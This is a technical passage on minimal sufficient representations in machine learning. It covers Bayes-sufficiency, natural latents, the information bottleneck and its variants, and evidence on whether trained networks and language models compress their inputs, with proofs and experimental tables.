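Their own result is that we can compress both variables at once. Let W be the minimal sufficient representation of X for predicting Y, and V the minimal sufficient representation of Y for predicting X. Then I(W;V) = I(X;Y). They prove this by checking the regions of an information diagram one at a time, and suspect that a better proof exists. This case has a short proof. Since W is sufficient, I(X;Y) = I(W;Y). V is also sufficient, so X ⊥ Y | V and therefore W ⊥ Y | V. Given V, the rest of Y gives no more information about W, so I(W;Y) = I(W;V).

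In *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) apply the construction to a single input and a single output, the case that matters for an encoder. Two inputs share a state exactly when P(Y | X = x) = P(Y | X = x′). They point out that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had already described this partition in 1971, in a theory of scientific explanation, though apparently no one had connected it to sufficient statistics. The information bottleneck, a method that balances compression against prediction, gives the same partition in the limit where prediction gets all the weight.

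Causal states have to predict the whole future. A shorter horizon gives a smaller representation, but one that can't always be updated from its previous value and the new observation. Wang and Dai's counterexample in its simplest form has three coin tosses, of which the third repeats the first. After the first toss, the second is equally likely to be heads or tails whatever the first result was, so the minimal representation for predicting one step ahead discards that result. After the second toss, predicting the third requires the discarded result.

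A causal state does not have this problem, since it contains everything relevant to later steps. Shalizi and Crutchfield assumed discrete observations and a process whose probabilities do not change over time. Wang and Dai proved sufficiency, minimality and the updating property without either assumption, though they still assumed the joint distribution was known.

### The minimal representation depends on the loss

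In the theorem, a sufficient representation must preserve the whole distribution of Y given X, but naming the likelier class requires less information. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, calls a representation *Bayes-sufficient* for a given joint distribution and loss if some rule that uses only the representation chooses an optimal action for almost every input.

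Suppose P(Y = 1) is 0.55 for one input and 0.95 for another. Under *zero-one loss*, which counts wrong answers, the best answer is 1 for both, so a representation can merge the two inputs. Under log loss, the best forecasts are 0.55 and 0.95, so the representation has to keep the inputs distinct.

The general theorem assumes that almost every input x has a single optimal action, a\*(x). A representation Z is then Bayes-sufficient if and only if a\*(X) is a function of Z, because any rule that acts optimally on the basis of Z must choose a\*(x) for almost every x, and so computes a\*(X) from Z. The minimal representation therefore groups inputs by their optimal action. Sevetlidis calls this partition the *Bayes quotient*, and it is again unique up to relabelling.

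| Loss | Optimal action for input x | Inputs with probabilities 0.55 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | The most probable class | Merge |
| Squared error | The mean of Y given x | Stay apart |
| Brier (squared error of a probability) | P(Y = 1 given x) | Stay apart |
| Log loss, finitely many classes | The probability of every class given x | Stay apart |
| Any strictly proper scoring rule | The whole distribution of Y given x | Stay apart |

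A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if reporting the true distribution is the only way to get the best expected score. With two classes, all the losses below the first row require the same partition, but when Y can take more values, the required partitions can differ. If Y is certainly 0 for one input and equally likely to be −1 or 1 for another, both means are 0, so the two inputs are merged under squared error but not under log loss. The distribution S determines the optimal action for every loss in the table, so it is the right thing to keep when we don't yet know the loss.

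The choice of loss can also determine whether the minimal representation is invariant. In the earlier pool, where hospital 1 supplies three quarters of the images, the probabilities for a, b, c and d are 0.925, 0.875, 0.25 and 0.15. Minimizing log loss requires keeping all four inputs apart, but minimizing zero-one loss requires only the invariant partition {a,b},{c,d}.

But that result depends on the costs, even when the data stay the same. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia costs five times as much as a false alarm. Treatment is then better whenever the probability of pneumonia exceeds 1/6, which is true for a, b and c. The minimal partition becomes {a,b,c},{d}, which uses the mark to divide the clear lungs. This partition is not invariant, because the probability of pneumonia in the block {d} is 0.10 at one hospital and 0.30 at the other.

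The uniqueness result fails when optimal actions are tied. If two actions are optimal for one input and only one of them is optimal for another, a representation can merge the inputs, because one action is optimal for both. Sevetlidis proves that in general a representation is Bayes-sufficient exactly when, for each of its values, some action is optimal for almost all the inputs mapped to that value.

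There may be no minimal representation when two predictions are equally good for some input. Suppose we predict a binary target under zero-one loss, and the target is 1 with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for three inputs, respectively. Both predictions are optimal for the second input, so we can merge it with either the first or the third. A minimal representation would have to be a function of both resulting partitions, so it would merge all three inputs, even though the first and third need different predictions.

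### What trained encoders keep

Sevetlidis tested whether trained networks follow this pattern. In the synthetic experiment, each case has a sign, plus or minus, and a strength from 1 to 5, with all ten combinations equally likely. For a plus, the probability that Y = 1 rises with strength from 0.55 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1, and for a minus it falls from 0.45 to 0.05. The sign alone is enough for classification, because the lowest possible error rate is 25 percent with or without the strength. For forecasting, the lowest possible average log loss is 0.811 bits with the sign alone and 0.727 bits with both.

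Adding an irrelevant seven-valued variable to the sign and strength changes neither optimum, but it raised the log loss of a predictor fitted to 10,000 examples from 0.728 to 0.732 bits. The loss rose because the predictor had to estimate seventy probabilities instead of ten.

The networks received a list of numbers rather than the variables themselves. The list contained a strong trace of the sign, weaker traces of the strength, and noise. Some networks learned to predict the more likely class and others the probability, each with a narrow or a wide encoder. Sevetlidis then froze each encoder and trained *probes*, small models that predict a chosen variable from the encoder's output. The table gives the probes' accuracy, averaged over thirty runs.

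| Encoder | Sign | Strength | Probability level (ten values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class, narrow | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.212 |
| Class, wide | 1.000 | 0.313 | 0.373 |
| Probability, narrow | 0.999 | 0.276 | 0.477 |
| Probability, wide | 1.000 | 0.476 | 0.576 |
| Random, wide | 0.860 | 0.347 | 0.317 |

An encoder that kept only the sign would score 0.2 in both of the last two columns, so the narrow classifier is close to minimal. The wide classifier kept information its task didn't need, but it may not have learned to keep it, since the random encoder scored even higher on strength. A wider network seems to let extra information through, and training for classification does little to penalize it.

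The second experiment used photographs of 277 species, in 106 genera and 40 families, from the wildlife image collection iNaturalist. Each species had 30 training images and 10 test images. Sevetlidis started from ResNet-18, an image network already trained on a large general collection, and trained copies of it to recognise families, genera or species. The wide encoders output 512 numbers and the narrow ones 64. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes, averaged over five runs.

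| Encoder | Family | Genus | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, narrow | 0.823 | 0.517 | 0.315 |
| Family, wide | 0.789 | 0.618 | 0.429 |
| Genus, wide | 0.772 | 0.699 | 0.491 |
| Species, narrow | 0.769 | 0.666 | 0.515 |
| Species, wide | 0.781 | 0.677 | 0.542 |
| No further training | 0.746 | 0.624 | 0.462 |

Each species belongs to one family, so a network trained only to predict families can discard differences between species within a family. The narrow family encoder discarded some of them. Its species score was only 0.315, and its size of 64 numbers does not explain this, because the narrow species encoder was the same size and scored 0.515. But 0.315 is still far above the chance level of less than 0.004. Recognising the family accounts for part of that, but the probe still scored 0.366 when it only had to choose among species of the correct family, so the encoder is far from minimal.

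The wide family encoder scored slightly lower on species than the network with no further training, so its surplus information probably comes from the earlier training. The experiment also varies the target, not the loss, so it is more an analogy for loss dependence than a test of it.

Probe scores are only indirect evidence about sufficiency. Wang and Dai give an example in which the input is two independent fair bits and the target is the second bit. Three receivers each do one bit worse than the best possible forecast. The first receives only the first bit. The second receives both bits, but its model can read only the first. The third receives both and could use them, but its poorly trained model always forecasts 50 percent. Only the first receiver fails because of its representation, and we can't tell from a low probe score which of the three failures has occurred.

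### Uniqueness without a target

All these results start from a chosen target. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replace it with agreement between two parts of the data. They imagine two agents who make the same predictions about observables X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different *latent variables*, which are unobserved quantities in a model. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latent is a function of the other's.

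Their answer uses two conditions on a latent Λ:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- *Redundancy*: each observable alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that satisfies both is *natural*. The standard example is a gas at equilibrium. We can measure its temperature almost exactly from either of two distant portions, and once we know the temperature, the detailed state of one portion gives us almost no information about the other.

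The central theorem is that any mediating latent Λ determines any redundant latent Λ′. Given a value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. For any value v, the conditional probability that Λ′ = v therefore equals its own square, so it must be 0 or 1, and Λ′ is constant once Λ is fixed.

A natural latent is therefore a function of every mediating latent, so two natural latents are functions of each other. The conditions are also necessary for the guarantee. X₁ and X₂ are both mediating latents, since each is constant once we know it. A latent that is a function of every mediating latent must be a function of X₁ and of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

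An encoder of X₁ is sufficient for predicting X₂ exactly when X₁ and X₂ are independent given its output. So a natural latent is the minimal sufficient representation of X₁ for predicting X₂, and also that of X₂ for predicting X₁. These two representations generally differ, and a natural latent exists only when each is a function of the other. In the sequence without consecutive 1s, the minimal representation of the past is its last symbol, and that of the future is its first symbol. Neither symbol determines the other, so the past and the future have no natural latent.

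Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately. They work with graphs, and *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* offers an algebraic alternative. In terms of entropy, the bound is

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

The terms on the right measure how far mediation fails for Λ and how far each observable falls short of determining Λ′. If they are all small, Λ almost determines Λ′.

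Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin whose bias, meaning its probability of heads, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in the first. The two batches are independent given the bias, so mediation is exact. The first batch determines its own majority result, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. By the inequality above, the bias also leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that result. Wentworth and Lorell first state a looser bound of 0.12 bits, which counts the redundancy error twice, and leave the sharper one as an exercise.

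Exact natural latents are rare. If every combination of values of X₁ and X₂ is possible, then f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) for all pairs, so Λ is constant and an exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent. A little noise is enough to make every combination possible. If two sensors report the same hidden fair bit, each with a 1 percent chance of error, all four pairs of reports can occur but the reports are related, so no exact natural latent exists. The hidden bit is still an approximate natural latent, with an error of 0.081 bits for each sensor. In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, Wentworth and Lorell themselves call the exact redundancy conditions too restrictive to have much practical relevance.

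The approximate theorem also has a weakness, because it assumes that the two agents make identical predictions. In *natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell hoped to prove that if the predictions were nearly identical, the agents' natural latents would contain nearly the same information, but they found a counterexample. Two people or networks that learn from separate finite samples will almost never agree exactly, so the theorem alone does not guarantee that they will share concepts.

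Natural latents can also miss information that only the observables together provide. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent, their natural latent is a constant. The minimal sufficient representation of the pair for predicting Y is Y itself, which carries one bit. If Y is added as a third observable, the three bits have no natural latent. Any two of them are independent, so a latent that each bit determines must be constant, but a constant leaves the third bit dependent on the other two.

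## Minimality measured in bits and the information bottleneck, from 1999

Defining minimality through functions doesn't allow trading a little predictive power for a much smaller representation, because one representation either is or is not a function of another. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) made this trade possible by measuring the representation's size in bits.

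Tishby and colleagues started from a problem in data compression. A recording of speech carries far more information than a transcript of the words, and a good compressor should keep only the parts that matter. The standard theory of lossy compression, *rate-distortion theory*, requires a distortion function that scores how bad each error is, but nobody knows the right one for speech. They instead used a second variable, such as the transcript, to determine what matters.

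### A price for each bit

The *information bottleneck* chooses the encoder p(z|x), the probability of output z for input x, that minimises

I(X;Z) − β · I(Z;Y).

The number β sets how many bits about the input we are willing to store to gain one more bit about the target.

Their solution uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is the average extra log loss from forecasting with q when the true distribution is p. The increase in log loss from replacing X with Z, I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), equals the average divergence between p(y|x) and p(y|z). The divergence therefore takes the place of the missing distortion function. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives three equations that the best encoder must satisfy together:

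p(z|x) = p(z) · exp(−β D(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z))) / N(x)

p(z) = Σₓ p(x) p(z|x)

p(y|z) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|z)

Here N(x) makes the probabilities for each x add up to 1, and the divergence uses natural logarithms. The first equation assigns an input mostly to outputs whose forecasts resemble its own, and β controls how strict the matching is. We can solve the equations by starting from a guess and applying each equation in turn. Tishby and colleagues proved that these updates converge, but not that the solution is unique. An encoder that ignores its input satisfies all three equations for every β, so an iteration that starts there stays there.

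In the four-letter example, where Y = 1 has probability 0.9 for a and b and 0.2 for c and d, the best encoders are:

| β | Bits about X | Bits about Y | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 2 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the input |
| 4 | 0.932 | 0.383 | Reports the wrong block for 1.2% of a and b, and for 0.5% of c and d |
| Towards infinity | 1 | 0.397 | The partition {a,b},{c,d} |

The first row follows because Z never carries more bits about Y than about X, so no code is worth storing when β is below 1. The threshold is higher with a noisy target. When β is very large, Tishby and colleagues describe a push towards arbitrarily detailed codes, but splitting the blocks of {a,b},{c,d} would use more bits without adding information about Y.

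With the two invented hospitals, exact sufficiency forced the encoder to keep the metal mark when hospital 1 supplied three quarters of the images. Keeping the mark takes one extra bit and improves prediction by only 0.009 bits, so for β between roughly 10 and 60 the best encoder is almost exactly {a,b},{c,d}, which is invariant again. But the bottleneck drops the mark because it is weak evidence, not because it is unstable. It would also drop a weak feature that worked the same way in every hospital, and it would keep a strong spurious one. Later work therefore adds a separate penalty for instability.

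### The fewest bits among sufficient representations

Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, connected the bit count to the older definition. They proved that, among the representations with the largest possible I(Z;Y), those with the smallest I(X;Z) are exactly the minimal sufficient statistics.

For finite X, this follows from the earlier result that every sufficient Z determines S, the conditional distribution of Y given X. Adding S to Z therefore adds nothing, and the chain rule for mutual information gives

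I(X;Z) = I(X;S) + I(X;Z|S) = H(S) + I(X;Z|S).

The last term cannot be negative, so no sufficient representation carries fewer than H(S) bits about X. A representation reaches this minimum exactly when I(X;Z|S) = 0, which means anything in Z beyond S is noise unrelated to the input. If Z is a fixed function of X, there is no such noise, so Z is a relabelling of S.

The theorem as stated is slightly too strong, since it allows random encoders. The earlier example of a block label with a coin toss attached is a counterexample. The last step of the published proof assumes that Z is a function of X, which excludes the coin toss. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* gives the corrected condition, I(X;Z|S) = 0.

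*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of self-supervised learning, motivates the bottleneck differently, by stating that most distributions lack exact minimal sufficient statistics. This is wrong for prediction, where S exists under mild conditions, though for most distributions it is not small. Shamir and colleagues cite the classical theorem that only exponential families, such as the normal distributions, have sufficient statistics whose dimension stays fixed as the sample grows.

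### Few outputs and small samples

Shamir and colleagues also asked why a small representation should help a learner who has only a sample. Take a fixed encoder with k possible outputs, a target with r possible values and a sample of m pairs. Let Î(Z;Y) be the mutual information calculated from the sample frequencies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|I(Z;Y) − Î(Z;Y)| ≤ (3k + 2) · log m · √(log(4/δ)) / √(2m) + ((r + 1)(k + 1) − 4)/m.

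The number of possible inputs does not appear in the error bound, so we can check a two-output encoder of images by seeing only a tiny fraction of all possible images. The bound's main term grows in proportion to the number of outputs, k, and the whole bound is about 375 times as large for an encoder with 1,000 outputs as for one with two.

The bound is loose, however. For a binary target, two outputs and 95 percent confidence, it allows an error of 0.24 bits with a million pairs. With 10,000 pairs it allows more than 1 bit, which guarantees nothing because a binary target carries at most 1 bit.

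The guarantees get weaker when learners choose the encoder using the same sample, as they usually do. One version of the bound grows with the square root of k times the number of possible inputs. Another falls as I(X;Z) falls, which supports using I(X;Z) as a penalty on complexity. But its constants grow as the rarest input becomes less likely, so they are enormous for images. All these bounds apply only to new samples from the same distribution, so they don't cover images from another hospital.

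### 0.50 and 0.52

Suppose that X has two equally likely values, and that Y = 1 with probability 0.50 for one and 0.52 for the other. The probabilities differ, so a minimal sufficient representation must keep the inputs apart, which takes 1 bit. Merging them would lose

h(0.51) − ½ (h(0.50) + h(0.52)) ≈ 0.0003 bits

of prediction, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If the second probability fell to 0.50, the minimal representation would be a constant with 0 bits. An arbitrarily small change in the data distribution can therefore add or remove a whole bit.

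This makes exact minimality nearly impossible to learn from data. A standard statistical test needs about 10,000 observations of each input to detect the difference between 0.50 and 0.52. Even if the true probabilities were equal, the observed frequencies would almost always differ a little, and a representation exactly sufficient for those frequencies would separate the inputs. The bottleneck is more sensible here because it merges the inputs for any β below about 2,500.

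Under zero-one loss, merging leaves the error rate unchanged at 49 percent. Silva, Tobar and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Interplay between Information Loss and Operation Loss in Representations*, turned this into a weaker kind of sufficiency. Let U be the best guess of Y from the full input. They require only that I(U;Y|Z) approach zero along a sequence of representations, so that in the limit U adds no information about Y beyond what Z provides. They prove that the error rate then approaches the lowest possible one. If we break the tie at 0.50 in favour of 1, U is constant in this example, and the merged representation meets their condition although it is not sufficient.

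### Infinite information in a deterministic network

Most neural networks are deterministic, and their inputs and outputs are lists of nearly continuous numbers. For such encoders, I(X;Z) is usually infinite. For example, if X is uniform between 0 and 1, Z = X/1000 determines all infinitely many binary digits of X. Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, point out that the theorem about fewest bits then holds in only one direction. A minimal sufficient representation still has the smallest I(X;Z), but if the value is infinite for every sufficient encoder, those that aren't minimal have the smallest value too.

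Some researchers sort the outputs into bins and calculate the information in the bin number. The result depends on the bins, and halving their width adds about one bit for each continuous coordinate. Others add random noise to the output, which makes I(X;Z) finite but dependent on the output's scale. A normally distributed output with the same spread as the noise carries 0.5 bits, and multiplying it by 10 before adding the noise raises this to 3.3 bits, although the network computes nothing new.

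Cvitkovic and Koliander replaced mutual information with a quantity they call *conserved differential information*:

C(X, f(X)) = H(f(X)) − E[log J(X)].

Here H is *differential entropy*, −∫ p log p, the continuous counterpart of entropy. J(x) measures how much f stretches or shrinks volume near x. It equals √det(DDᵀ), where D is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x.

For X uniform between −1 and 1, the encoder f(x) = x/1000 has a differential entropy of −8.97 bits and an average log J of −9.97 bits, so C = 1 bit. Leaving x unchanged also gives 1 bit, so scale no longer affects C. The encoder f(x) = |x| gives 0 bits because it discards the sign, which carries 1 bit. In general, C stays the same when we apply an invertible function to the output and falls when we apply a non-invertible one.

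The MASS learning training method minimises H(Y|f(X)) + β C(X, f(X)). A larger β means more compression, the opposite of its effect in the information bottleneck. The goal is a representation that is minimal among those a given kind of network can compute, since the network may be unable to produce the true minimal one.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a slight compression penalty barely changed accuracy, and the heaviest one lowered it. A 20-layer network with 40,000 training images reached 81.7 percent with ordinary training. With MASS, it reached 81.5 percent without the compression term, 81.6 percent with a slight penalty and 75.8 percent with the heaviest. With 2,500 images, where compression ought to help most, the figures were 50.0, 50.2, 50.1 and 38.2 percent, in the same order. MASS gave this network better probability estimates, except with 2,500 images.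 Calculating J made training take about eight times as long.

### When the input determines the target

Many classification tasks assume one correct label for each image, so Y is a function of X. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed that the trade-off between compression and prediction degenerates in this case.

In the four-letter example, the best I(Z;Y) for each I(X;Z) traces a curve, and varying β moves us along it. If X determines Y, the curve consists of two straight lines. It rises by one bit for each bit Z stores about X until Z contains all H(Y) bits about Y, and then it is flat. For any β above 1, the solution is the corner where the lines meet, and Z is just the label. At β = 1, every point on the rising line is equally good. We therefore can't get intermediate amounts of compression by adjusting β.

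The intermediate points can also be reached by a trivial encoder, which outputs the correct label with some fixed probability and a blank otherwise. The blank carries no information about which images resemble each other, yet no encoder with the same number of bits predicts better.

Kolchinsky and colleagues fixed the adjustment problem by squaring the compression term, so that each extra bit in Z adds a larger penalty than the last. They tested both versions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with noise added to a two-number representation. Training with the ordinary objective produced only three solutions: no compression, ten tight clusters, one for each digit, and a single cluster. Training with the squared objective also produced solutions with six and three clusters. One of the three-cluster solutions gave 1 and 7 a cluster each and merged the other eight digits, and repeated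 runs merged different digits. The squared penalty therefore controls how much the encoder compresses but doesn't ensure that the groups make sense.

Approximately the same problem appears when Y is almost a function of X. It also appears in nearly every training set, because each image usually occurs only once and so has a single observed label, however noisy the true relation is. For that sample alone, the minimal sufficient representation of each image is its observed label, even if the label is a mistake. A learner needs some further restriction to recover probabilities such as 0.9 and 0.2.

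The degeneracy is convenient for someone who wants only the minimal sufficient representation, since any β above 1 gives it. But it rules out a proposal that a trained network's early layers predict better and its later layers compress more. If the network makes no errors on the data, its last layer determines the label. Every earlier layer must then determine the label too, so later layers can be more compressed without predicting any worse.

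### Information that a decoder can read

Mutual information does not change under a one-to-one recoding. This is a strength for the theory of sufficiency, but it means that mutual information does not measure how easily a classifier can use a representation. Let U and Y be independent fair bits, and let U xor Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The pairs (U, Y) and (U, U xor Y) are recodings of each other, so both contain 1 bit of information about Y. A linear classifier can read Y directly from the first pair. Logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, can do no better on the second pair than forecast 50 percent for every input, the same as with no data.

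In *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020), the definitions depend on a class V of decoders, such as linear classifiers or networks of a given size. The information that V can use is

I_V(Z→Y) = H(Y) − (lowest average log loss of any decoder in V).

For logistic regression, this is 1 bit for the first pair and 0 for the second. A representation is *V-sufficient* if it maximizes I_V(Z→Y). If V contains every possible decoder, I_V(Z→Y) is ordinary mutual information.

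This version of minimality concerns inputs with the same label. For example, all the pictures of cats could be given arbitrary extra labels. A V-sufficient representation is *V-minimal* if it gives decoders in V as little information as possible, ideally none, about such extra labels, averaged over all ways of assigning them. One possible extra label is whether a picture was in the training set. If no decoder in V can tell training cats from new cats, a decoder in V that classifies the training cats correctly must also classify the new ones correctly.

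Dubois and colleagues prove that, with such a representation, every decoder in V that fits the training data best also achieves the lowest possible expected loss on new data. The theorem assumes that the input determines the label, so it does not cover noisy targets like the one in the four-letter example.

To train an encoder this way, they attached several extra decoders, trained to predict arbitrary labels within each class, and adjusted the encoder to make those decoders fail. They then froze the encoder and searched for decoders that fit the training images but did badly on test images. The table gives the test log loss (lower is better) for the worst decoder they found and for the average one.

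| How the encoder was trained | Worst decoder | Average decoder |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 10.23 | 4.62 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units) | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| Penalty on an approximation to I(X;Z) | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| Decodable bottleneck, smaller decoders | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Decodable bottleneck, matching decoders | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Decodable bottleneck, larger decoders | 1.94 | 1.74 |

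In theory, larger decoders should work as well as matching ones, because hiding information from a more capable decoder also hides it from a weaker one. In practice, the larger ones gave worse results, probably because the amount of information a larger class of decoders can extract is harder to estimate from a sample. Ordinary mutual information is the extreme case, with no limit on the decoder. The method's advantage also depends on the test, and it did slightly worse than dropout in standard classification, where nobody searches for bad decoders.

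The measure also correlates with the gap between training and test accuracy in networks trained without it. Across 562 image networks that all fitted their training data, the rank correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.39 for the best of four existing measures.

### Does training compress?

In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky predicted that a network would first gain information about its target and then lose irrelevant information about its input. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks in 2017, estimating the information by sorting activations into bins. By 2019 other groups had shown that this loss of information could depend on the network's activation function, and that networks could generalise without it. Dubois and colleagues cite invertible networks as a counterexample to any general need for compression, because they also perform well but by construction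 lose no information about the input.

*Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) returns to the question at larger scale, for networks that learn without human labels, for example by predicting one view of an image from another. It measures compression by the rate I(X;Z) and distortion by the average divergence between predictions made from X and from Z. It argues that the best encoder for unknown future targets should produce normally distributed outputs, as some successful training methods already require.

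The ideal representation is a probability distribution over K outcomes. If we have no reason to favour any region of the space of such distributions, we should spread the representations uniformly over it, according to the maximum entropy principle. We can generate a uniform point by drawing K exponential variables and dividing each by their sum, and each exponential variable is the sum of two squared normal variables. An encoder with 2K independent normal outputs can therefore represent the uniform spread.

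The paper presents the normal shape as a direct consequence of the bottleneck principle, but also notes that invertible recodings do not change the bottleneck objective. The objective alone therefore can't favour one shape over another. The preference for the normal shape comes from the maximum entropy assumption and from the convenience of normal variables in training. The construction also uses more coordinates than necessary. Each pair of normal variables has a radius, which affects the forecast, and an angle, which does not, so a network could store irrelevant details in the K angles.

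Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, estimated I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) in large language models, which predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. They rescaled each internal vector to length 1 and compared its direction with a set of random directions. They then divided each vector among these directions, with more weight on the closer ones, as a soft form of binning. Averaging the weights over many vectors gives a distribution whose entropy is easy to calculate. To estimate I(X;Z), they subtracted from this entropy the average entropy among vectors with the same current token, or the same sequence of up to four tokens. For I(Z;Y), they used the tokens that follow. The data were 10,000 samples of web text.

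In OLMo2 7B, an open model with saved checkpoints, information about the next token rose first. It then held steady during most of training while information about the current token fell. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but then fluctuated and drifted away from the compressed state. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* reports that language-model training instead switches repeatedly between improving prediction and reducing the entropy of the representation. It uses a different measure, matrix-based entropy, so the two results are hard to compare.

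Conklin and colleagues score each model by the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) and call a ratio near 1 optimal. Across 47 models, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. Information about X alone had a correlation of −0.38, and information about Y alone had almost none. The ratio did not predict how well models followed instructions.

An encoder with a high ratio is not necessarily minimal sufficient. In the four-letter example, the minimal sufficient partition scores only 0.397, because the target is noisy and the encoder must keep 1 bit about the input to gain 0.397 bits about the target. The β = 4 encoder scores 0.411, and the best encoders that keep almost no information score nearly 0.5. An encoder can therefore raise its ratio by discarding useful information. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the true limit can be stricter than a ratio of 1, and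 use the simpler line for illustration.

They also caution that their estimates are useful for comparing models on the same text but are not the true entropies. A model that gives every passage a different internal vector has lost no information about the passages in Shannon's sense. For such a model, "forgetting", measured as a fall in I(X;Z), means that vectors for different tokens have become harder to tell apart at the resolution of the soft bins. A decoder with finer resolution might still separate them.

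## How minimality removes variation unrelated to the target, from 2014

A photograph of a cup depends on the cup, but also on the lighting, the camera angle and whatever stands in front of the cup. If the target is the kind of object, these other factors are nuisances, meaning variation unrelated to the target. *Visual Representations* (Soatto and Chiuso, 2014) defined an ideal summary of an image as one that is minimal sufficient for the task and invariant to nuisances. Achille and Soatto later argued that invariance doesn't need to be a separate requirement, because compression alone removes the information a sufficient representation doesn't need.

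### Invariance as a separate requirement

Soatto and Chiuso treat the scene as the unknown parameter and start from the likelihood, which is a minimal sufficient statistic. To handle an unknown camera rotation, we can calculate the likelihood for every possible rotation and keep either the largest value or an average. Rotating the image doesn't change the largest value, because the set of rotated images stays the same. The average is also unchanged, but only if it weights all rotations equally rather than, for example, giving more weight to upright images.

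Soatto and Chiuso use these two constructions to dispute the common belief that invariance reduces discriminating power. Both keep the information needed to identify the scene, but they are complex because each is a function over all possible scenes. A practical version samples a few rotations, averages around each one and takes the largest result. The last two steps correspond to mean-pooling and max-pooling, which image networks already use to merge neighbouring values.

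*Visual Scene Representations* (Soatto, Dong and Karianakis, 2014) describes an earlier form of the definition, which required a maximal invariant. That requires nuisances to form a group, so that every transformation has an inverse. Occlusion has no inverse, because no transformation of the image restores what an object in front has hidden. Soatto and Chiuso therefore settled for invariants that are sufficient for the task. The task also determines what counts as a nuisance. The camera's viewpoint is a nuisance for recognising a cup, but a robot that has to steer around the cup needs it.

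Later work also relaxed the meaning of "invariant". For Soatto and Chiuso, an invariant stays constant when the nuisance changes. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) requires only that an invariant be uninformative about the nuisance, which is the independence condition Achille and Soatto use.

A representation can be independent of a variable and still change when that variable changes. Suppose a camera photographs a 6 or a 9, equally often, and is upside down one time in ten. Turning the camera over always changes the digit we see. But whichever digit we see, the probability that the camera is upside down is still one in ten, so the visible digit is independent of the camera's position. Predicting the actual digit from the visible one still depends on how often the camera is upside down, so independence in the training data does not ensure that the prediction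 stays reliable if that rate changes.

### The bound

Let N be a nuisance and Z a sufficient representation that depends on Y and N only through the input X. Achille and Soatto prove that

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The right side is the number of bits Z carries about the input beyond those needed for the target. The proof has four steps:

1. Z learns about Y and N only through X, so I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(Z;X) by the data-processing inequality.
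2. The chain rule splits the left side into I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N).
3. Since N is independent of Y, I(Z;Y|N) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z,N). Extra knowledge cannot raise average uncertainty, so this is at least H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = I(Z;Y).
4. Z is sufficient, so I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y).

Achille and Soatto also show how close a nuisance can come to the bound. If Y is discrete, there is always some N independent of Y such that Y and N together determine X. We can think of N as the random seed of an image generator that receives the label as its instruction. For this nuisance, step 1 is an equality, and I(Z;N) falls short of the bound by

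ε = I(Z;Y|N) − I(X;Y).

This shortfall is at least 0, and it is at most H(Y|X) because I(Z;Y|N) cannot exceed H(Y). If the input determines the target, H(Y|X) = 0, so the seed attains the bound.

Achille and Soatto reject as too weak the definition of a nuisance as something that adds no information about Y once X is known. If X determines Y, nothing can add such information, so every variable would be a nuisance, including Y itself.

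A sufficient representation is *maximally insensitive* to N if no other sufficient representation carries less information about N. Minimal sufficient representations have this property for every nuisance, which can be proved without the bound. The conditional distribution S = P(Y | X) is a function of every sufficient Z, so I(S;N) ≤ I(Z;N) by the data processing inequality.

Conversely, if Z is sufficient but carries more bits about X than S does, then Z carries information about some nuisance. To construct this nuisance, we draw one input in advance from each block of the minimal partition, at its usual frequency within the block, and let X be the draw from whichever block occurs. The list of draws is independent of both the target and the block, so it is a nuisance and S carries no information about it. Z carries I(Z;X|S) bits about it, which is all of Z's surplus over S. The metal mark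 in the evenly pooled X-rays was a nuisance of this kind.

### Noise and stacked layers

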